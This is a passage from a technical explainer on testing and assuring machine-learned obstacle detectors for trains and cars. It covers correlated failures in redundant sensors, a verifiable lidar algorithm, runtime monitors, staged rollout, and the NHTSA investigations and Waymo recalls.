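| 6 | 0.0000004% | 0.26% |

With six channels, the train now misses 2 × 10⁻⁴ obstacles per hour, or about one every 194 days. That is about 2,000 times the limit and 600,000 times the calculated rate. The five extra channels reduce the miss rate only about 16-fold.

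Adding channels helps little, because in a hard scene each new channel still misses 61% of what the others missed. Meeting the limit would take 22 channels, whereas three would be enough if the train met only easy scenes. Identifying the hard scenes and keeping the train out of them would therefore achieve more than adding channels.

Different networks tend to misclassify the same images. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to classify handwritten letters and ordinary photographs, then measured the correlation between their errors, where 0 again means independence. The correlation was 0.71 to 0.74 when both networks had the same training data. Giving each network its own training images lowered it to between 0.57 and 0.66, while changing the architecture or the random starting values made almost no difference. The correlation in the example with hard scenes is 0.45,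 which is lower than for any of these pairs.

Training networks to have uncorrelated errors worked, but made them less accurate. Showing each network a three-dimensional digit from a different side, as a simple imitation of different sensors, reduced the correlation more efficiently, but not enough to achieve the potential saving in test data. These were toy problems with high error rates, so the figures may not carry over to obstacle detectors.

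### Can a test show that misses are independent?

Gleirscher and colleagues propose a test for their third step. Both channels process the same images, and an explanation method marks the pixels that were essential to each channel's result. A chi-squared test, a standard check for dependence, then compares the two sets of marked pixels. If the test shows dependence, engineers retrain the network or change its structure. Otherwise, they treat the misses as independent and multiply the miss rates.

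Two channels that rely on different pixels can still fail together. One might recognise people by their legs and the other by their heads, but low sun can wash out the whole person, and both channels then miss them. A test that requires the marked pixels to vary independently could also reject a good pair. Two working channels should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, and these lie in roughly the same part of both images. If the marked pixels did vary independently, at least one channel would probably be responding to the background.

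Comparing the misses themselves makes more sense. In 1,000 independent encounters, two independent channels that each miss 4% of obstacles would both miss the same obstacle 1.6 times on average. The channels in the example would do so about 19 times, which a tester would notice. But a correlation of 0.01 would raise the average only from 1.6 to 2.0, too small a difference to detect in 1,000 encounters.

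Small correlations matter when the limit is strict. Gottschalk and colleagues give the approximation

joint miss rate ≈ correlation × p + p²

If the train had two channels, each with the permitted 1.1 misses per 1,000, a correlation of 0.01 between their errors would put their joint miss rate at ten times the limit. For the German car, the same correlation raises the required test data for two channels from 52 million to 37 billion frames. Proving the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly, because both require measuring how often the two channels miss the same obstacle.

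Checking channels in pairs is not enough either. Suppose each of six channels misses 4% of encounters, all six miss together in 0.16%, and every other miss involves just one channel. Any two channels then miss together in 0.16% of encounters, exactly as independent channels would. All 15 pairs would pass a test of independence, but the six channels together would miss as often as two independent channels.

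A safety case should therefore word this evidence carefully. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives an example with two cameras that each detect 85% of vehicles, and multiplies their miss rates to claim that both miss a vehicle about 2% of the time. For another claim, its sample evidence is that failures "have been observed to be independent with 90% confidence". A statistical test that finds no dependence does not show, with 90% confidence, that the failures are independent.

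The tester can make a weaker claim without assuming that the channels fail independently. If at least one of the six channels reports the obstacle in each of 3,000 independent encounters, the joint miss rate is below 0.1%. That bound is one-fortieth of a single channel's 4% miss rate, but still more than 800 times the limit.

### Cameras and lidars that miss the same objects

Different kinds of sensor should share fewer weaknesses than six cameras do. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on the same nuScenes recordings and noted which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. Their results give these miss rates:

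| Distance | Camera | Lidar | Both, if independent | Both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10 to 30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30 to 50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |

Distance explains some of the overall dependence, because faraway objects are hard for both sensors. But the dependence remains within each distance range and within object classes. For example, both detectors missed the same 23% of the cars, compared with the 12% expected if their misses were independent.

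The measured rate is only 1.2 times the independent one at long range and 1.8 times at short range. This factor is the c of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, and a value of 1.8 would add little to the testing they need. But that value is not a reliable guide to better detectors. The factor cannot exceed two when both sensors miss more than half of all objects, but it could be as high as 1,000 for two detectors that each miss one object in 1,000. In the table, the factor rises as the miss rates fall.

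The miss rates are much higher than a vehicle's would be, because they are measured on single frames, include heavily hidden objects, and treat a badly placed box as a miss. Some of the camera's misses are position errors, since a camera can detect a car and still get its distance wrong.

Cao and colleagues did not test radar. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) considers it reasonable to assume that sensors fail independently when, for example, direct sunlight blinds the camera while the radar keeps measuring distances. The assumption can fail when the calibration between sensors is wrong. Each sensor then seems to work properly, but their measurements no longer line up. It can also fail when bad weather coincides with a worn or displaced sensor. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) concludes that combining sensors that work on different principles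 can reduce the shared causes of missed objects but not eliminate them.

The number of sensors is therefore a poor measure of redundancy. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the capabilities and failure conditions that the sensors cover. A front radar and a roof lidar provide two channels for detecting a truck ahead, but perhaps only one for detecting a child beside the rear wheel. A network that combines all sensor data internally counts as only one channel. Gottschalk and colleagues point out that such a network can only be tested as a whole.

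### Estimating reliability without labels

Redundant sensors might also save the work of labelling. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) cites papers by Berk and colleagues, who proposed estimating the reliability of sensors from their redundancy, without a reference record of which objects were really there. A fleet could then produce evidence of its sensors' reliability on every trip.

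The simplest version of this idea resembles the earlier estimate from two annotators. The tester takes all the objects that the lidar reports and calculates the share that the camera also reports. If the two sensors miss objects independently, this share is an estimate of the camera's detection rate.

In Cao and colleagues' counts, the two sensors' misses are not independent. The camera found 63% of the objects that the lidar found, so a tester who assumed independence would estimate that the camera misses 37% of objects, when it actually misses 54%. The tester would also conclude that the two sensors together miss 7% of objects, when they actually miss 31%. Both errors make the sensors look safer than they are, because objects that are hard for both sensors drop out of the calculation.

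The method therefore needs a model of the dependence. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes two models for the number of sensors that fail at once. The binomial model assumes independence. In the beta-binomial model, the failure rate varies from one situation to the next, as it does for Eckhardt and Lee, and follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. Applied to the freight train's six channels, with a miss rate of 4% each, the choice of model matters a great deal:

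| How misses are related | Correlation between two channels | Misses per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Beta-binomial | 0.01 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Beta-binomial | 0.034 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Beta-binomial | 0.45 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5% hard scenes | 0.45 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Either all six miss or only one | 0 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |

Under the beta-binomial model, the design tolerates correlation only below about 0.034. For the camera and lidar detectors, the correlation was 0.16 within 10 m and 0.40 overall. The last row has no correlation between pairs but still exceeds the limit by a factor of more than 1,000. Sensor data alone cannot show which row is right, because an obstacle that every channel misses leaves no record.

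### A simple channel with a provable limit

Engineers can add a channel whose failures they can predict, instead of measuring how two learned channels fail together. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) analyses Depth Clustering, a lidar algorithm that uses no machine learning. The algorithm does not need to recognise what an obstacle is, because the vehicle can avoid a collision knowing only how far away the obstacle is and which part of the road it blocks.

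A rotating lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, 64 in this example, so each scan consists of columns of points. The algorithm treats the lowest point in each column as ground and works upwards, calculating the slope between each pair of neighbouring points. On a flat road, the slope stays near zero. If it changes by more than 10 degrees from one pair to the next, the algorithm marks the upper point and every point above it as part of an obstacle.

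Suppose two neighbouring beams hit the vertical back of a stopped car. The line between these two points has a slope of 90 degrees, and the line from the last ground point to the lower of the two has a slope between 0 and 90 degrees. The slope therefore goes from 0 to 90 degrees in two steps, so at least one of these steps must be 45 degrees or more, which is well above the threshold. The algorithm always detects such a car, whatever its colour or shape.

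If only one beam hits the obstacle, detection depends on how far in front of it the last ground point lies. If the beam hits 30 cm above the road and the ground point is 1 m in front, the slope is 17 degrees and the algorithm detects the obstacle. If the ground point is 3 m in front, the slope is 6 degrees and the algorithm misses it. Bansal and colleagues used the beam angles and the height of the lidar to calculate how tall an obstacle must be at each distance for the algorithm to always detect it. For the lidar on Waymo's cars, this height was less than half a metre everywhere within the 75 m range. They extended the analysis to sloping surfaces, raised obstacles, hills and small measurement errors.

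The guarantee has three conditions:

- Every beam that hits something within range must return a measurable signal. Fog, rain, dust and smoke can prevent this, as can very reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces.
- The obstacle must be wide enough for a beam to hit it, which means about 18 cm at 75 m.
- At least one beam must hit the ground in front of the obstacle. For this lidar, that excludes anything closer than 6.7 m, so the car needs other sensors there.

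They then ran the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo. Of 98,224 labelled obstacles, 7,565 were far enough away for the method to apply and could have led to a collision. An automatic comparison found 7,402 of them detected and 163 possibly missed. They inspected the 163 by eye and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and the other ten to a vehicle that the algorithm had split into several boxes, which left no misses.

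The test adds little to the proof. The 7,565 obstacles are labels in successive frames, and 16 scenes without a miss support only a claim that fewer than 17% of scenes contain a miss. Most labelled cars and people are also much taller than half a metre, so the scenes hardly test the half-metre limit. The proof covers the step that separates obstacles from the ground but not the later steps that group points and remove noise. A noise filter could delete a real obstacle.

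### From a guaranteed distance to a safe speed

*Perception Simplex* (2022) builds a vehicle around this algorithm. A conventional driving system with neural networks drives the car. A separate safety layer runs Depth Clustering and brakes if it finds an obstacle on a collision course that the networks have not reported. The safe speed v follows from the guaranteed detection distance D, after subtracting a safety margin:

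D = v × L + v² ÷ (2a)

Here L is the reaction time and a is the deceleration. In the paper's simulation, the obstacle was the back of a car, 0.75 m high, and the formula gave a safe speed of 17.7 m/s, or 64 km/h. That speed corresponds to a guaranteed distance of only about 21 m, although the simulated lidar had a range of 100 m.

The simulation covered 240 combinations of speed, distance and configuration, with ten runs of each. When the networks failed to report the car ahead, the safety layer did as well as braking from the start at speeds below the safe speed, but there were more collisions above it. The calculation assumed a reaction time of 0.01 seconds, but the safety layer's two parts together took up to 0.048 seconds, not counting the wait for new data. If scans arrive ten times a second, the safe speed falls to about 60 km/h.

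The guarantee applies to obstacles that stand still or move away, so it would not cover a pedestrian who steps in front of the car. The safety layer can only brake. If the networks report an obstacle, the safety layer leaves the response to the driving system, even if the car then hits the obstacle. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) adapts the approach to air taxis.

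A range of 75 m is far too short for the freight train, which needs 900 m to stop from 120 km/h. The method is more useful in a shunting yard. The Dutch passenger train needed about 50 m to stop from 34 km/h, which is within range. But engineers would have to derive the limits again for railways, because rails and ballast are not flat like a road.

With the guarantee, the learned detector only needs testing on demands outside the guarantee's conditions. Suppose these are 2% of all demands, because of fog or a very low obstacle, for example. The learned detector is then allowed to miss six in 100,000 of them, and the tester needs 50,000 of them without a miss instead of 2.5 million demands of all kinds. These 50,000 must still come from the conditions that are probably hardest for the learned detector. The saving depends on a sound proof and a reliable estimate of the 2%, but it does not require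 the two channels to fail independently.

### The cost in false alarms

When any channel can stop the vehicle, every channel's false alarms count. Suppose three channels each miss 4% of obstacles and each raise a false alarm on one in 1,000 stretches of empty track. If the false alarms are independent, the voting rule has these effects:

| The train stops if | Misses per million obstacles, independent | Misses per million, with 5% hard scenes | False alarms per million empty stretches |
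|---|---|---|---|
| Any channel reports an obstacle | 64 | 11,400 | 3,000 |
| At least two do | 4,700 | 33,400 | 3 |
| All three do | 115,000 | 75,300 | 0.001 |

Majority voting nearly eliminates false alarms, so it suits a fast car with traffic behind it. But with hard scenes, it reduces the miss rate only from 4% to 3.3%. Stopping whenever any channel detects an obstacle always gives the fewest misses but the most false alarms.

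The names of these rules can be ambiguous. In Gleirscher and colleagues' "three-out-of-three" system, all three modules must agree that the track is clear before the train may continue, so one report of an obstacle is enough to stop it. Someone else might use the same name for a system in which all three must report an obstacle before the train stops. A requirement should therefore specify whether the modules must agree for the train to continue or for it to stop.

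If the freight train's operator accepts one needless stop in 720 hours, the six channels must share that allowance. If their false alarms never coincide, each channel may cause only one stop in 4,320 hours, or one in about 156 million frames. Dependence between channels loosens this limit, because two channels that misclassify the same signpost as a person stop the train only once. If there are still too many needless stops, engineers can raise the channels' score thresholds, but each channel will then miss more than the 4% assumed at the start of the calculation.

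## Monitoring, updates and evidence after release

A detector that misses one obstacle in 25 would be less dangerous if the train received a warning whenever the detector was likely to fail. Programs called runtime monitors try to provide this warning by running alongside the detector and continually checking whether its output is reliable enough to use. If it isn't, the vehicle slows down, stops or alerts a driver to take over.

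### What monitors look for

| Monitor for | Signal | How engineers test it | What it can overlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded sensors | Blur, low contrast, overexposed pixels, too few lidar returns | Cover, wet or dazzle the sensor | A person missed in a clear image |
| Unfamiliar inputs | How far the network's internal values lie from those for training images | Leave some kinds of scene out of training, then show them | A missed person in an ordinary-looking scene |
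| Disagreement over time | Objects that vanish, reappear or change class | Delete detections from recorded tracks | A person missed in every frame |
| Physical implausibility | Impossible sizes, positions or speeds | Corrupt the detector's output | An empty list of objects, which is always plausible |

A plausibility monitor would reject a detection of a car that jumps 10 m between frames 0.1 seconds apart, because that implies a speed of 360 km/h. In the Tempe crash, a monitor that checks whether classifications stay consistent over time would have had a useful signal, because the system had already changed its classification of the woman twice by 4.2 seconds before impact. The SUV was then about 80 m away and could have stopped in half that distance.

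A monitor reduces the hazard rate only through the misses that it flags early enough for the vehicle to respond:

dangerous misses per hour = demands per hour × miss rate × share of misses not flagged in time

If a single camera channel on the freight train has a miss rate of 4%, a monitor that flags 90% of misses leaves 0.4% of demands both missed and unflagged, more than 3,000 times the limit of 1.2 per million. To meet the limit, the monitor may overlook at most 30 in every million misses. Demonstrating this requires 100,000 independent misses, all of them flagged, and the detector would need about 2.5 million demands to produce that many. A monitor can therefore make a moderately reliable detector considerably safer, but it doesn't remove the need for extensive testing.

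The share of misses that a monitor catches has to be measured on frames in which the detector fails. Suppose 700 of 1,000 misses happen in fog and 300 in clear weather, and the monitor raises an alarm in 95% of the foggy cases but only 1% of the clear ones. A test with only foggy images would give a share of 95%, although the monitor catches 67% of all misses.

Published separation scores also make monitors seem more effective than they are. Confidence in Patel and Jung's lidar experiment scored about 0.85. If confidence is normally distributed with equal spread for correct and wrong detections, a monitor with this score that may reject only 1% of correct detections catches about 19% of wrong ones. It passes the rest, which are confident errors like the 17% of accepted boxes that were wrong in rain. Under the same assumption and rejection limit, the camera network whose confidence scored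 0.54 at recognising degraded images would catch between 1% and 2% of those images.

False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. If it checks the camera once a second and raises a false alarm in one check in 10,000, it stops the train about every 2.8 hours. To keep needless stops to one in 720 hours, it can raise only one false alarm in 2.6 million checks. Slowing down instead of stopping makes false alarms less disruptive, but a driver who gets many needless warnings may start to ignore them.

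### A visibility monitor under investigation

Tesla's driver-assistance system FSD (Full Self-Driving) relies only on cameras to steer and brake while a driver supervises. When Tesla began removing radar in mid-2021, it added a monitor that is supposed to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA started investigating this monitor in October 2024 and upgraded the case in March 2026 to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. An engineering analysis is a deeper investigation and does not mean that NHTSA has found a defect.

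NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes so far, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the monitor failed to recognise common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. An alert that late counts as a miss in the formula above. Tesla's replies revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, so the detector had failed as well as the monitor.

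Tesla began developing an improved monitor in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla's own analysts concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla has also said publicly that a new way of processing camera data, "direct photon-counting", eliminates the degradation caused by glare. NHTSA remains concerned about both the original and the updated monitor, and is examining six more incidents.

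Nobody can calculate the monitor's miss rate from these crashes, because they exclude the occasions when it worked. The record of crashes may also be incomplete, since Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly.

In July, NHTSA asked Tesla for the missing numbers. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) requires counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses for two versions of the monitor, along with their thresholds and the number of training examples with fog, glare or dust. Tesla must also say how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility and alert the driver, and why the company changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. For each update that reduced false braking in poor visibility, Tesla must say whether misses increased. The reply was due on 12 August.

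On the day of that letter, NHTSA closed a 2022 investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it found little demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Needless braking annoys drivers immediately, but they may not notice a missing alert until a crash, so a manufacturer that relies on complaints will tend to hear about the less dangerous error first.

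### Releasing a detector in stages

An operator can limit the harm from undiscovered faults by releasing the detector gradually. For the freight train, the procedure could look like this:

1. Start in a shunting yard at 30 km/h, in good visibility, with someone on board who can brake.
2. Decide in advance how long the stage will last and what counts as a failure. A missed obstacle counts even if the person on board prevents the collision.
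3. Run the stage. After a failure, go back to the previous stage, and treat the repaired detector as a new one.
4. If there was no failure, update the bound. A hundred trains gather 30,000 hours in less than two weeks, which supports a rate below one in 10,000 hours.
5. Widen one condition, such as the number of trains, the speed or the weather, and begin the next stage.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini call the underlying reasoning "bootstrapping". Each period of safe operation justifies some confidence in the next one, long before the operator can demonstrate that the system meets its final target. They use the conservative Bayesian approach described earlier, but to predict whether the next stage will be free of failures rather than to calculate test hours.

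A simple version starts with a belief of strength θ that the detector's failure rate is negligible. If this belief is wrong, the rate is some unknown λ. After T hours without a failure,

probability of surviving t more hours = [θ + (1 − θ) × e^(−λ(T + t))] ÷ [θ + (1 − θ) × e^(−λT)]

The analyst then uses the λ that makes this probability lowest. A detector with a very high λ would probably have failed already, and one with a very low λ will probably survive the next stage too, so the worst value lies in between. The resulting upper limits on the chance of a failure depend only on θ and on how long the next stage is compared with all the earlier operation:

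| Length of next stage | 90% sure at the start | 50% sure | No useful prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of past operation | 0.4% | 2.6% | 9% |
| Equal to past operation | 2.6% | 17% | 50% |
| Three times past operation | 4.9% | 30% | 75% |
| Nine times past operation | 7.1% | 40% | 90% |

The last column follows from Littlewood and Strigini's formula. In the other two columns, the risk never exceeds the initial doubt of 10% or 50%, however long the next stage is.

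Suppose an assessor was 90% sure at the start that the failure rate was no higher than 10⁻⁹ per hour, and the freight trains have since run for 270,000 hours without a failure, which takes 100 trains less than four months. The chance of a failure in the next 270,000 hours is then at most 2.7%, or about 10⁻⁷ per hour. The same assessor would need 7.5 million hours of operation to be 95% confident that the rate is below 10⁻⁷. The claim from the shorter period is weaker because it covers only the next 270,000 hours, and the true rate could still be 27 times the 10⁻⁷ limit.

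The argument assumes that the operator notices every failure and that neither the detector nor its conditions change. Adding trains on the same line roughly meets these assumptions, but raising the speed or running in snow requires a new argument, because the detector may fail more often in those conditions. The 90% confidence is also as hard to justify as before. At the start there is no past operation to draw on, and the chance of a failure could be as high as the full 10% doubt, so the first stage needs someone on board.

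### After retraining

A manufacturer can count the old detector's operating hours towards approval of a retrained one only if it can argue that the new version is no worse.

Regression tests replay past failures to check that the new version handles them. They are necessary and easy to run, but they provide little evidence about the miss rate, because these failures are usually in the training data by then.

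A paired comparison runs both versions on the same independent encounters. For example, the old version might miss 40 of 10,000 obstacles and the new one 30, with the new version fixing 25 misses and introducing 15. If both versions were equally good, at least 25 of the 40 differences would favour the new version about 8% of the time, so the test does not establish an improvement. The 15 new misses are also worth examining individually, since they may have a common cause.

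The comparison can extend the old evidence to the new version, because

new miss rate ≤ old miss rate + share of obstacles that only the new version misses

Annotators need to examine only the encounters in which the two versions' outputs differ. If the versions disagree in one encounter in 1,000, a comparison on 2.5 million encounters leaves 2,500 to review. This reduces the reviewing but not the number of encounters the comparison needs. If the old version's misses already account for half of the freight train's limit, the manufacturer needs five million encounters without a new miss to show that any new misses stay within the other half.

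Shadow running collects such encounters in service. The new version processes live sensor data while the old version, or a human driver, controls the vehicle. At two encounters a day each, 5,000 ordinary trains would gather 2.5 million in about eight months. This does not test the new version's own decisions, because the old version or the human sets the speed and determines what the sensors see. If the old version always slows down early, the new one never has to detect an obstacle at full speed. Running both networks on one computer can also delay frames.

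In *High-Speed FCW & AEB Testing of Tesla Model 3's Across Software Updates*, Harrington and Nagarajan (2025) repeated track tests of collision warning and emergency braking as the software changed. They ran 148 tests over four calendar years, using five 2018–2020 Model 3 cars. The cars approached stationary vehicles and dummy vehicles at 35 to 80 mph (56 to 129 km/h), by day and by night. The tests covered Tesla's change in 2022 from cameras, radar and ultrasound to cameras alone. The warnings were consistent and repeatable in all tests and software versions, and where the cars braked automatically, peak deceleration exceeded 1 g.

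This is good evidence that the updates did not break the warning for a stationary vehicle on a test track. If all 148 runs were independent and produced a timely warning, they would support a miss rate below 2%, but only for all versions combined. Half as many runs on one version would support a miss rate below 4% for that version. The tests varied the speed, the target, the warning setting and the time of day, so they provide little evidence about the glare and dust in EA26002. That investigation also concerns a different function of the car.

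An update can also introduce a fault. Waymo's recall over cars driving past stopped school buses, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, covers software from the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November release, which suggests that the August release introduced the problem or made it worse. Waymo's field monitoring found the first listed event on 22 September, 33 days after the August release. The car had slowed to 5 mph for the bus, then driven on before the bus retracted its stop arm. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the fix had worked. Most of the violations it is examining happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

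### Waymo's closed freeway lanes

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car drove past a ramp closure sign into a planned freeway construction zone in Phoenix. Five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it introduced countermeasures, but on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo imposed new restrictions and in June recalled 3,871 driving systems, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car if it might be in one. Waymo began installing it on 16 June and resumed freeway driving nine days later.

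The problem returned in the autumn, when Waymo recorded eight closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 6 November, Waymo updated the software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars entered freeway lanes closed off with cones, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide. Waymo's second recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and in late November the company was still working on a permanent remedy.

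Three days could have established little about the update. Eight events in 37 days is an average of one every 4.6 days. By the zero-failure rule, Waymo would have needed about 14 days without an event, at the same amount of freeway driving, to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen below that. Even this figure assumes that events are independent, but the 13 entries in April and May fell on only three days, which suggests that cars with the same software met the same or similar closures and made the same mistake. In a large fleet, one unusual road layout can cause several failures before anyone reacts.

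The official descriptions only partly separate failures of perception from failures of planning:

| Case | What the record says | Which part failed |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, Phoenix, April | The cars did not recognise closure signs | Perception |
| Waymo, Bay Area, May | The cars gave priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone | Unclear |
| Waymo, autumn | The cars improperly recognised closed lanes and failed to avoid them | Apparently both |
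| Tesla, EA26002 | FSD lost or never detected a vehicle ahead, and alerts came late or not at all | Perception and monitor |

The cause is clearer in another Waymo recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that on faster roads, a car may slow down but not stop after detecting a lane that may be too flooded to cross. A better detector would not fix this fault, because the car has already detected the lane. For the Bay Area events, an engineer would need each car's log to see whether the software had detected the cones before it chose its path.

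Waymo attributes the autumn events to unusual circumstances, says that none caused a collision or injury, and points to its low rate of injury crashes. After the June recall, it told ABC7 Los Angeles (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026) that it had "identified an area of improvement". California's regulator disagreed, calling the freeway driving an imminent hazard because people and equipment were present in the construction zones. Waymo's crash comparison with human drivers cannot settle this disagreement because it leaves out freeways. Even if it included them, it would not count a car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anyone.
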